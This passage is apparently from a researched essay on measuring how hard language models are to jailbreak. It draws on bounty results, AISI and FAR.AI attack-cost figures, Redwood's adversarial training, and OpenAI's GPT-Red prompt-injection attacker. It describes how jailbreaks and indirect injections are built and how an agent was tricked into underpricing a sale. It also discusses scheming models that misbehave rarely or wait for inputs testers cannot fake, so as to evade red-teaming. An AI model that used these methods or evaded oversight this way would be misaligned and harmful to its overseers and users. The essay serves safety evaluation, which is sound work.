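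The rate at which a system refuses ordinary users is better evidence of progress. The prototype withstood its bounty but refused 44% of traffic. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks for the last-generation system, which refused 0.073%, and none for the production system, which refused 0.050%. Still, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty participants hadn't found any that drew out as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

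A jailbreak can also leave the attacker with a less capable model. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Timm and colleagues warn against relying on this loss, citing more recent research in which it disappeared as models became more capable.

### Hours of expert time

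The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of 10 minutes with more than 7 hours is the best-known figure of this kind. The institute attacked two different systems, and only the second required it to invent an attack, though the comparison is easy to misread as a before-and-after test. The institute attributes the progress of the best-defended systems to several measures that companies added, including new safety training, filters that monitor conversations, and faster fixes for reported jailbreaks, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

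In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of the institute's red team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". His figures show that it depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful ones, a thirtyfold difference. Attack time also differed tenfold among the latest models from different companies, with some taking about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. A single number of hours for "a model" can therefore mislead badly.

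Davies credits the gains to deliberate investment by companies, and doesn't think models become robust simply by becoming more capable. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public contest it ran with Gray Swan, a security company. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute also found that models with public weights could be broken very quickly, because users can strip out the safeguards.

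A newer result is similar to the 7 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably from the same test. The six hours apply to safeguards that OpenAI then updated, and a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

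Hours counted from when attackers first encounter a model leave out their preparation. The Star describes Davies's team using its own algorithm, which sent a chatbot thousands of automated queries until the attack succeeded. Davies said the team had been attacking models for two years and had become more sophisticated whenever the defenders improved. Such hours also include only human time, which is an increasingly incomplete measure of effort. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems.

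AISI's latest tests of OpenAI's late-2026 models don't provide a comparable figure. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured what the models could do with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the testers didn't have to break them.

### What goes into a price

Timm and colleagues avoid some of these problems by having software run the same attacks on every model. They built their 1,000 random candidates from 67 components, most of them taken from known jailbreak methods. They first test each candidate on eight harmful requests in each of five domains. If it succeeds on at least half the requests in a domain, they test it on 24 more from that domain. If it again succeeds on at least half, they test it on all 72 and apply the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

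This procedure gave the average costs of about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every candidate failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so their lower bound of more than $14,200 is the cost of testing 333 candidates, the number the rule of three implies.

This implies a testing cost of roughly $43 per candidate. The same arithmetic for Grok 4.5, with 63 finds at $58 each among 1,000 candidates, gives less than $4. These figures are approximate because Timm and colleagues also correct for duplicate candidates, but they suggest that much of the gap in dollars comes from the price of a test. The two strongest models look at least 245 times as hard to break as Grok 4.5 when effort is measured in dollars, and at least 21 times as hard when it is measured in candidates. Attackers do have to pay the provider's prices, so the dollar figure isn't wrong, but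 a provider that halved its prices would look half as robust without having changed its safeguards.

The money mostly goes to queries. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, describes the costs for the two weaker models as API credits, which providers charge for access to their models. These costs leave out skill, which matters a great deal. Timm and colleagues had one experienced red-teamer assemble another 500 candidates from the same building blocks. Against Grok 4.5, 385 (77%) were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 231 (46%) were, compared with 2%. Somebody with that person's experience would need only a couple of tries against either model. None of the 500 worked on the two stronger models.

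The expert and the random search found the weaker models weak in largely the same places. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of those two models and five domains. This is decent evidence that low-effort random testing can find the weak spots, even if it gives a poor estimate of how much effort an expert would need.

The automatic judge also affects the measured effort. In a check against 600 human labels, it missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks and counted about 2% of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured success rate of 75%. Some universal jailbreaks therefore probably went uncounted, and the true effort needed to find one may be lower. Timm and colleagues acknowledge the missed cases but don't think they change the comparison between models.

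Two measures of effort can differ widely, as they did for GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues tested it in late June 2026 and found no universal jailbreak with either the random or the expert-guided candidates, yet AISI's experts had developed one in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain some of the difference. The method may also explain some of it, because Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adjust to the model's responses, partly because of their cost. A lower bound of thousands of dollars applies to one way of searching, and an expert searching differently may pay less.

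Effort also does not always rise from one version of a model to the next. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 in biology and none for Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, they found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more.

### How much of this was adversarial training

The figures in these studies measure whole defences, of which adversarial training is at most one part. None of the studies repeats the injury experiment's design, in which Ziegler and colleagues changed only the training data and timed attackers before and after.

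Adversarial training, in a loose sense, played some part in Anthropic's classifiers. Sharma and colleagues prompted a language model with descriptions of known jailbreak methods, had it write new attacks, and added these to the training data. They don't report keeping only attacks that had beaten the classifier, as strict adversarial training would require. They found that classifiers generally became more robust when the training data included more kinds of alteration, such as translations and paraphrases, but they don't report how many attacker hours this added.

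They also tested the layers of the defence on a sample of queries from the bounty. About 16% succeeded against a model without safety training and 14% against the normally trained model. Adding the classifier for messages reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding the one for answers reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the gain on these queries came from the separate classifier that screens messages before they reach the model.

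The step from the last-generation system to the exchange classifier is even clearer, because Cunningham and colleagues used no special training for it. They had the classifier that already checked messages read the answers as well. Finds per query fell by about half, though that figure is very uncertain because there were only two finds against the new system. Their probe learned from the same kind of data as the other classifiers. They list better training data from automated red-teaming as one of the things that might help in future.

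OpenAI used adversarial training on GPT-5.6, with its own GPT-Red as the attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, so their test can't show whether that training made any difference. They attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences.

A fortyfold increase in the expert hours needed to defeat a whole system is not evidence that training on failures alone increases effort fortyfold. The best controlled estimate of that effect is still the doubling that Ziegler and colleagues found on a much smaller model. The distinction hardly matters to somebody who only wants to know how hard a model is to misuse, since an attacker has to defeat the whole system.

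### Whether the prizes were large enough

A bounty can measure only the effort that its prizes attract. If a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's prototype took 1,570 hours on average, the top prize of $15,000 came to less than $10 an hour, before allowing for the risk of earning nothing. Anyone who suspected this would have stopped early or settled for a partial payment. Sharma and colleagues accept that better incentives might have led participants to find stronger attacks, and note that participants could be paid for answers with only half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

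Money was not everyone's motive, since people attacked Anthropic's public demonstration for two days before the company offered any. Sharma and colleagues also gave their participants help that a criminal would lack, including a description of the defence and feedback on which answers had passed. But a hostile government could pay attackers' salaries for years, and a bounty of this size does not test a defence against that much effort.

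Larger prizes don't necessarily bring more attackers. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports on a contest with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. When Gray Swan began its public contests in September 2024, participants broke the easiest models within minutes, and clever participants could usually break the best-defended ones within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the newer contests, where participants try to hijack AI agents, need far more technical skill, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to take part.

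If effort determines who can misuse a model, this is good news, because fewer people could do so. It also makes the measurements harder to interpret, because when no one finds an attack for a long time, the system may be strong or the best attackers may have gone elsewhere. The barrier may also be lower than it sounds. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

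### When only the first attacker pays

A universal jailbreak is reusable, so only one person may need to put in the effort of finding it. AISI's 10-minute result is an example, since somebody else had already found the attack and made it public. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* similarly reports that some of the jailbreaks that worked in FAR.AI's tests had parts that a person could find online in about fifteen minutes. If finding a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours and copying it takes ten minutes, the long search delays the first misuse but doesn't deter people who copy the jailbreak afterwards.

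Defenders mainly reply that they can fix the jailbreaks they learn about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually do so. An attacker who publishes a jailbreak also reveals it to the company, but keeping it secret stops others from easily copying it, which is what made it so dangerous. If companies fix jailbreaks quickly, later attackers may have to repeat the effort.

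Later attackers will probably need less effort than the first, because they can adapt an existing idea instead of inventing one. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, because companies patch them, but say that the underlying idea often survives in a new form. Patching also depends on somebody reporting the problem, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that researchers have no safe and reliable way to do so. Companies also can't take back answers that a model has already given, or patch copies of a model whose weights are public.

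FAR.AI also objects that an attacker who finds one model too expensive to break will probably try another. If Claude Fable 5 costs more than $14,200 to break and Grok 4.5 costs $58, the attacker needs to spend only $58, provided that Grok can give the same help. FAR.AI concludes that every leading model needs a minimum standard of protection. The UK AI Security Institute's argument about delay still partly holds, because a strong defence delays attackers if the best-defended model is also the most capable. The length of that delay depends on how soon a less protected model becomes as capable, and the institute estimated in 2025 that openly available models were only four to eight months behind.

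## Whether rising effort is evidence of fewer rare failures

Attacker effort is close to what a company wants to measure when it is worried about misuse. If the worry is that the system might cause a catastrophe on its own, the company needs to know the failure rate in actual use, which is too low to measure directly, so it has to infer the rate from attacker effort. Researchers disagree about how strong this inference is, and Redwood Research has published good arguments on both sides.

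### Why a slower search should mean fewer failures

Red-teamers choose their inputs, can try again after a near miss, and in Redwood's experiment could see how each edit changed the classifier's score. They should therefore find most kinds of failure long before ordinary users, who run into failures only by accident. If red-teamers used to find a failure every few minutes and now need days, the natural explanation is that fewer are left.

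In its 2022 announcement of the injury results, Redwood Research described adversarial training as something to repeat until "the worst failures are no longer particularly bad". Nobody can list in advance every sign from which a model might work out that it is in real use. The team therefore wanted a classifier that was reliable in many kinds of unusual situations, and hoped it would then also cope with dangerous situations that no attacker had thought of. They expected such methods to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but didn't know by how much, and thought that success against hidden bad goals might take some luck. They later added a note that they no longer fully stood by the part of the post that describes this hope.

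Ziegler gave Filan another justification for measuring effort, one that doesn't depend on ordinary inputs. The classifier checks a generator's output, and a future generator might try to get something harmful past it. That generator would choose what the classifier sees, so the mix of sentences in today's stories wouldn't matter. The relevant measure would be how hard it is to "sneak something by this filter", and companies have much the same concern about human misusers. The argument's weakness is that contractors have to stand in for the generator, and a capable generator might search far better than they can.

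Ziegler's hopes for adversarial training also depended on many rounds of attack and retraining. In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, he argued that these would eventually force contractors to write failures that looked just like ordinary stories, and that training on those should reduce failures on ordinary stories too. If he is right, a rise in effort is little evidence of a lower failure rate in the early rounds but good evidence in the later ones. He also warned that, even with much more capable systems, a model may learn to defend only against the particular attacks it was trained on if those attacks are too weak to fool it.

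### What has to stay the same

Effort describes a search, and a search can slow down for reasons that have nothing to do with how the system behaves in use. Suppose an attacker makes *r* attempts per hour. As before, *p* is the failure rate in actual use and *A* is the search advantage, so each attempt succeeds with probability *A*·*p*. The attacker finds *r*·*A*·*p* failures per hour on average, and the mean time per find is

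*T* = 1/(*r*·*A*·*p*)

If *T* doubles after training, the product *r*·*A*·*p* has halved. The failure rate *p* has halved only if *r* and *A* stayed the same. *T* would also double if *p* stayed the same and either the attackers lost half their advantage or each attempt took twice as long.

Counting queries instead of hours removes the need to estimate *r*, because the logs record how many attempts the attacker made, but *A* remains unknown. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, similarly describes a red team as a process with some probability of generating a catastrophic input. That probability may be above zero even if the team never finds such an input. Knowing it exactly would still give only the product *A*·*p*. The center also warns that the catastrophic inputs a system meets in practice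 may be very different from those used in training.

Training on an attacker's own finds is likely to lower *A*. Suppose a classifier lets through 30 injuries per million sentences in use, one in oddly worded text and 29 in normal prose. Contractors who edit text word by word produce a lot of odd text, so suppose half of their finds are in such text. If training eliminates only the failures on odd text, the contractors lose half their finds and *T* doubles from 13 minutes to 26, but the failure rate falls from 30 per million to 29.

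Ziegler suspected that the classifier had learned the telltale signs of edited text, which would mean that *A* fell. The estimated failure rate dropped from 30 to 22 per million while *T* doubled. Taken at face value, the lower failure rate accounts for a factor of about 1.4 in that increase, and a drop in *r*·*A* accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.5. But the intervals for both failure-rate estimates reach down to zero, so the true split could be almost anything. The flat results at looser thresholds suggest that most of the change was in *A*.

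The same illustration gives some support to Ziegler's hopes about repeated rounds. Once the failures on odd text are gone, every failure the contractors still find comes from normal prose. If training then doubles *T* again, it has probably removed failures that matter in use. But nobody knows how many failures on odd text the contractors could exploit before they ran out.

Attackers may also find failures on inputs that never occur in use. These failures contribute nothing to *p*, so fixing them makes *T* longer without changing the failure rate. Redwood let its contractors write continuations that the generator was unlikely to produce, because requiring realistic ones would have slowed them down. Ziegler told Filan that the team had considered training only on text the generator would actually output, but decided that the extra rule would confuse contractors and that more data was better.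 That seems a sensible choice for training, but it means that an unknown share of the failures the contractors found did not affect the failure rate with that generator.

A commenter on Redwood's announcement suggested that future projects pick tasks where false alarms matter as much as misses. This would help because a classifier that has merely become suspicious of strange wording will also reject harmless text that is strangely worded, and a test that penalised false alarms on such text would reveal the problem.

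Other outsiders thought Redwood should have expected a weak result. Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect image classifiers, mostly without success, even against attackers who could make only barely visible changes, whereas Redwood's contractors could change anything they liked. An adviser to Redwood replied that any ambitious project that fails looks doomed in hindsight, and blamed the execution, not the choice of problem. This dispute was more about whether adversarial training would work than about how to measure it. Still, the record with images gives some weight to the possibility that only *A* fell.

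The search advantage can also be very large. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, points out that game-playing systems such as AlphaZero are superhuman but highly vulnerable to attack. Such a system hardly ever fails against ordinary opponents but often fails against one who has studied its weaknesses. FAR.AI concludes that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average performance as systems improve. A short *T* is therefore poor evidence of a high failure rate, and comparing *T* between two systems is a poor way to tell which fails more in ordinary use.

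Rising effort is still some evidence that *p* fell. Suppose that before an experiment somebody thinks three outcomes equally likely: the training does nothing, it halves only *A*, or it halves *p*. If *T* doubles, that rules out the first outcome and raises the probability that *p* fell from one in three to one in two. This increase is modest, and timing the same attackers for longer won't make it larger. A flat *T* would have been more informative, because it would have been a good reason to think that *p* had not fallen.

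### An illustration: 8,700 hours

Suppose, despite all this, that *r* and *A* never change, so that *T* rises in strict proportion as *p* falls. Redwood's final classifier let through about 2 injuries per 100,000 sentences, and contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes per find. To get to one failure in a billion, *p* has to fall by a factor of 20,000, and *T* has to rise by the same factor:

26 minutes × 20,000 = 520,000 minutes ≈ 8,700 hours

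This is more than four years of full-time work per failure found. Reaching it would take between fourteen and fifteen doublings like the one Redwood achieved. The figure illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate for any real system.

Such a calculation, if it worked, would make demonstrating a low failure rate much cheaper. By the rule of three, attackers would have to search for about 26,000 hours without finding a failure to show that the mean time to find one is above 8,700 hours. At the rate Redwood paid its contractors, about $8 for 13 minutes, this would cost a little under $1 million. Demonstrating the same failure rate by random sampling would take three billion labelled snippets, which would cost $1 billion at Redwood's price of roughly 33 cents each.

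The calculation fails badly if even a few of the failures are of a kind that attackers never find. Suppose 1% of the original failures, or 2 in 10 million sentences, are of this kind. Training can then raise *T* far beyond 8,700 hours, but *p* will never drop below 2 in 10 million, which is 200 times the target, and no one could detect this from the effort figures.

A steady decline in *A* weakens the evidence almost as much. If *A* and *p* contribute equally to every increase in *T*, a 20,000-fold rise in *T* means *p* has fallen only about 140-fold, to roughly one in 7 million.

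The starting failure rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0 to 56 per million for the final classifier. If the rate was 56 per million, the attacker effort equivalent to one failure in a billion is about 24,000 hours. If it was one per million, the equivalent is about 430 hours.

It also matters which failures count, because most of the ones the contractors found were borderline. Ziegler guessed, in reply to a comment on the announcement, that someone without tools would need at least several hours to find a "crisp" failure of the final classifier. If only crisp failures resemble a catastrophe, then both 26 minutes and 2 in 100,000 are the wrong numbers to start from, and Redwood's random sample contained too few crisp failures to give a better estimate of *p*.

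### A system that is trying to pass

The failures discussed so far have been mistakes. In Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* (2024), Buck Shlegeris considers the worse case of scheming models, which have badly wrong goals and deliberately try to defeat their developer's safety measures. Behavioural red-teaming means searching hard, before release, for inputs on which the model does something very bad. Shlegeris thinks this search might well produce strong evidence that a model is scheming, but he doesn't think a search that finds nothing can provide strong evidence that it isn't.

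Shlegeris expresses this as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely a result is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance of scheming at 20% and wants to lower that estimate to about 1% before releasing the model. That takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 20. He thinks red-teaming might provide a factor of 2, which would lower the estimate to only about 11%. Even a test that gives the right answer nine times out of ten has a factor of 9, which would leave the estimate at nearly 3%.

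One reason for his pessimism is that a scheming model could misbehave very rarely, on an arbitrary selection of inputs. Shlegeris assumes that a developer can test a model on about 0.1% as many inputs as it will receive in use. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in 100 million, it has a 99% chance of passing a test of a million inputs, but it would cause ten catastrophes on average over a billion inputs in use.

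For a model like this, the search advantage in the formula falls to 1. When the model acts does not depend on how cleverly the input is designed, so an expert attacker does no better than someone typing at random. At one attempt per minute, finding a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs would take about 17 million hours instead of 8,700.

A scheming model could also wait for an input that testers couldn't plausibly have made. Shlegeris's example is a very long record of work inside an AI company, containing research papers written after the model's training and the results of experiments the model ran itself. He thinks testers could perhaps fake such a record, but that this might take a huge amount of effort and they might find it very hard to be sure they had left no sign of the forgery. Against this strategy, *A* is less than 1 and may be close to zero, because red-teamers are less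 likely than ordinary users to supply the input the model is waiting for.

Redwood's announcement gives the simpler example of a model that misbehaves once it sees a valid Bitcoin blockchain long enough to suggest that the year is 2030. An attacker who knew this rule might still be unable to produce the input. Filan's transcript quotes another example from Ziegler and colleagues, of a model that fails whenever a certain scrambling function turns its input into a number beginning with 80 zero bits. This example is less convincing because only about one input in 10²⁴ would qualify, so a service handling a billion inputs per second would take nearly 40 million years to receive one.

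According to Shlegeris, a clean test result is weaker evidence after adversarial training than without it. A scheming model that trains on artificial attacks might learn to distinguish them from real inputs, or might become more careful whenever an input looks artificial. Attackers would then need longer to find a failure, even though the model was as dangerous as before. Shlegeris adds that a developer who got alarming results could train the model on those examples and run the test again.

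Searching harder for bad behavior doesn't settle whether a model is scheming either. Current models are fragile enough that a sufficiently powerful automated search will probably make any of them misbehave, scheming or not, so even terrible behavior may only show that the model was confused. If the search finds nothing, the developer still has to work out whether it would have caught a scheming model.

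Shlegeris notes that failing rarely is a poor strategy for a scheming model that will get only a few chances to cause a catastrophe, because it would probably miss them all. The model also has to think of a suitable strategy and follow it reliably, though he considers it fairly likely that early transformative AI systems will be able to do both.

The Alignment Research Center expects that even a skilled deceiver will sometimes mistake a test for a real situation. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless model is very unlikely to take one by accident. Measuring even a small probability of catastrophic behaviour would therefore be enough to expose a deceptive model. A red team would probably never see such rare behaviour, so the center hopes to estimate its probability from the network's structure, without finding an input that triggers it. When the center published the proposal,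 its approach had not yet done better than existing sampling methods in experiments.

Tom Davidson is more optimistic about testing and, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, expects that there will be evidence if a model is scheming. He argues that if weak schemers behave well, developers can have them do a lot of work on better tests for the next generation, and a later model would have to be much smarter to defeat those tests at the first attempt. This argument is reasonable if the weak schemers do the work honestly. Shlegeris thinks a scheming model that had to write test inputs might well plant signs in them that reveal they are tests.

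### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether the gain from training carries over to attackers whose finds were not used in it. If people with different methods also need twice as long, *p* has probably fallen; if they don't, the training has mostly lowered *A* for one group of contractors. The 8,700-hour calculation also depends on failures following one law, from those found in minutes to those expected once in a billion inputs. Tests must also resemble real opportunities for harm closely enough that the system behaves the same way in both. Ziegler's hopes for repeated retraining depend mainly on gains carrying over. Shlegeris's doubts would remain even if the gains carried over to every human attacker, because a scheming model could recognise all of them as testers.

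## Whether the gain holds against different and stronger attackers

Each attacker has its own search advantage, so adversarial training can make a model much harder for one attacker to break without making it any harder for another.

### Earlier defences and the attackers that followed

Early evidence that a defence may not hold against different attacks came from image classifiers. Many attacks on them calculate which small change to a picture would most increase the classifier's error, and then make that change. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) argue that developers who test against one convenient attack may end up with models whose failures that attack simply doesn't find. They attacked several recent defences with search methods that don't need this calculation, and the classifiers' accuracy fell to near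 zero. The defences had lowered *A* for the usual attack but had done little against the others.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence for training over many rounds. People wrote examples to fool a model that judged whether a statement followed from a passage, and the researchers updated the model over 20 rounds. Models trained on these examples made 26% fewer errors on a test set curated by experts than models trained on examples people had written without trying to fool a model. Earlier studies had stopped after one to three rounds and often found little benefit outside adversarial tests.

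This supports Ziegler's hope that repeated rounds would eventually improve performance on inputs the attackers hadn't written. But errors fell by only a quarter, far less than the 20,000-fold reduction in the earlier illustration. The study also used only a small set of passages, which was easier to cover in 20 rounds.

Go programs fared worse. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to protect programs that play far better than any human: training on positions constructed from a known attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably exploited the same weakness in different ways, so the training had fixed only particular examples of it. Go should be a favourable case for the defender, because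 the rules are fixed and the winner is clear.

Language models have shown much the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks, adapting their methods to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Those figures may well have been correct for the attacks the developers had tried.

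### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is an attempt to solve this problem by training a better attacker. It specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions that conflict with what a model's developer or user wants. The attacker can type these instructions into the chat (a direct injection) or hide them in something the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page (an indirect injection).

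Each round of training starts with an ordinary task, a defender model, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data. The attacker may usually change only one thing the defender will read. It drafts an attack, tests it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and rejected attacks earn no reward. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place, and the outcome determines the rewards.

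When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attack. When they trained one against nine defenders, it found attacks tailored to each, many of which didn't work on the other eight. Attackers whose targets stayed fixed during training were less effective against other targets. These results suggest that search advantage is specific to each pair of attacker and model, and can't safely be assumed to hold for a new pair.

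GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and was trained against a varied set of OpenAI's models, up to and including GPT-5.5 itself. The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses on reinforcement learning for a production model.

To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues recreated scenarios from a public contest in which human red-teamers had attacked AI agents. None of these scenarios had appeared in GPT-Red's training. They report that against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%. Part of that lead comes from being able to test attacks on the defender first. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack, and did much better when it could test attacks beforehand. The comparison also doesn't measure effort, because it doesn't weigh the hours humans spent against the computation GPT-Red used. Wallace and colleagues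 caution that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not.

In another experiment, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. Both made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Anyone who had measured effort with GPT-5.5 alone might have concluded that the agent had few weaknesses left.

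GPT-Red also succeeded against a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. This is evidence that GPT-Red's skill carries over to systems it didn't train on.

### One failure in 2,000 queries

After finishing GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The largest of the resulting models, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines this rate as successful attacks divided by queries to the defender, so GPT-Red needed about 2,000 queries per successful attack.

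Indirect injections succeeded much more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives Sol's failure rate on them as 3.77%, or about one success for the attacker in every 27 queries. The two smaller models in the family did slightly better, at 3.32% and 2.94%. If every query had the same independent chance of success, GPT-Red would need about 1,400 direct attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once against Sol, but only about 18 indirect ones. In practice the failures probably cluster in a few weak scenarios, where an attacker would need far fewer attempts.

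Neither the paper nor OpenAI's announcement reports a new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6. The test was harder than replaying old attacks, because GPT-Red could adjust its drafts to GPT-5.6's responses. But GPT-Red had learned its general strategies on earlier models, and GPT-5.6 had trained on examples of them, so the 0.05% figure measures resistance to a known attacker.

GPT-Red's history is a reason for caution. OpenAI had trained several models before GPT-5.6 against earlier versions of the attacker, and each was more robust than the last. Yet the finished GPT-Red could still reliably break all of them, including GPT-5.5. Training against one generation of attackers had not protected a model from the next, much as in Go. Wallace and colleagues expect more robust models to help them train even stronger attackers, so they presumably expect those attackers to find failures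 in GPT-5.6 too.

The researchers kept some tests separate from training. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each area of use and all coding-agent tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. The tests deliberately include hard attacks, and labeling errors make a perfect score impossible in some cases. The results therefore don't contradict the 0.05% failure rate, but they show how much a failure rate depends on the attacks used to measure it.

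GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack in a dataset from the contest, although the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success. This is encouraging because the attacks did not come from GPT-Red. But the people who wrote them did so before GPT-5.6 existed and could not revise them when they failed, so the result gives little evidence of how long the same people would need to break the new model if they could attack it directly.

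The gain doesn't seem to extend to attacks that pursue a harmful request over several turns of conversation. In OpenAI's test of such attacks, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had received less training on jailbreaks and on long conversations, so this was roughly what one would expect if models mainly learn to resist the kinds of attack their attackers were trained on. OpenAI was still developing the test and regarded its results as only a rough guide.

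### Outside attacks on the next model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 after further training of the same kind, allows a better comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for Sol. GPT-Red's effort therefore rose from about 27 queries per successful injection to about 476.

Gray Swan tested the same two models on 1,810 attacks from its public contests earlier in 2026. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed.

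| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, failures per query | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan's indirect injections, success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3.2-fold |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks, requests not refused | 41% | 8.5% | 4.8-fold |

The first two rows use different units. If each of Gray Swan's 15 attempts had the same chance of success, the success rate per attempt would be about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a roughly 3.5-fold reduction. Astra was therefore roughly 18 times as hard to break as Sol for an attacker OpenAI knew well, but only three or four times as hard for outsiders' attacks.

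This is the clearest sign so far that some of the gain carries over and some doesn't, but it isn't a controlled measurement. The two tests use different scenarios, and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with added safeguards. Astra also differs from Sol in much more than its adversarial training, so other changes may explain part of the gain in the outside test. Nobody rewrote Gray Swan's attacks for Astra, so the gain against a determined outsider might be less than threefold.

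The last row comes from a separate OpenAI announcement. Sol failed on 41% of these requests and on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Both figures are correct, but they count different things, which is another reason to check how each failure rate is defined.

OpenAI improved its jailbreak tests for Astra by keeping some attackers out of training. Half the prompts in a fixed-prompt test came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. The attackers in the conversation test were also new to Astra and, according to OpenAI, quite different from those it had trained against. Astra did better than earlier models in that test, where Sol had shown no clear gain. This is good evidence that robustness can carry over to unfamiliar attackers, though the test still compares whole models, and OpenAI designed both the training and the test.

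### What counts as a failure

The result also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 combinations of jailbreak techniques for FAR.AI without finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. Using only automated attacks, Franco obtained 620 harmful answers from the same model and 1,315 from Claude Opus 4.8 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026).

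Franco started with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults to malware. The attacker was an openly available model with its safety training removed. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four judged it harmful. Successful attacks usually worked within one or two steps.

The two studies are compatible because FAR.AI was looking for one method that works on most requests in a domain, while Franco counted every request that produced a harmful answer. They also roughly agree where their subjects overlap. In cybersecurity, Franco's most effective attack worked on only 0.6% of requests to Fable 5. The model was weakest on misinformation, which is unlike FAR.AI's examples of dangerous domains, such as chemical weapons. Franco also left out safeguards such as output filters, which would have made the attacks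 succeed less often in actual use.

Franco's counts can be turned into attempts per harmful answer for the three kinds of attack that covered every category on both models:

| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | How much harder Fable 5 was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search that adapts to the model's answers | 12 | 20 | 1.7 times |
| A single persuasive rewording | 33 | 237 | 7.1 times |
| Fixed disguises for the request | 587 | 2,762 | 4.7 times |

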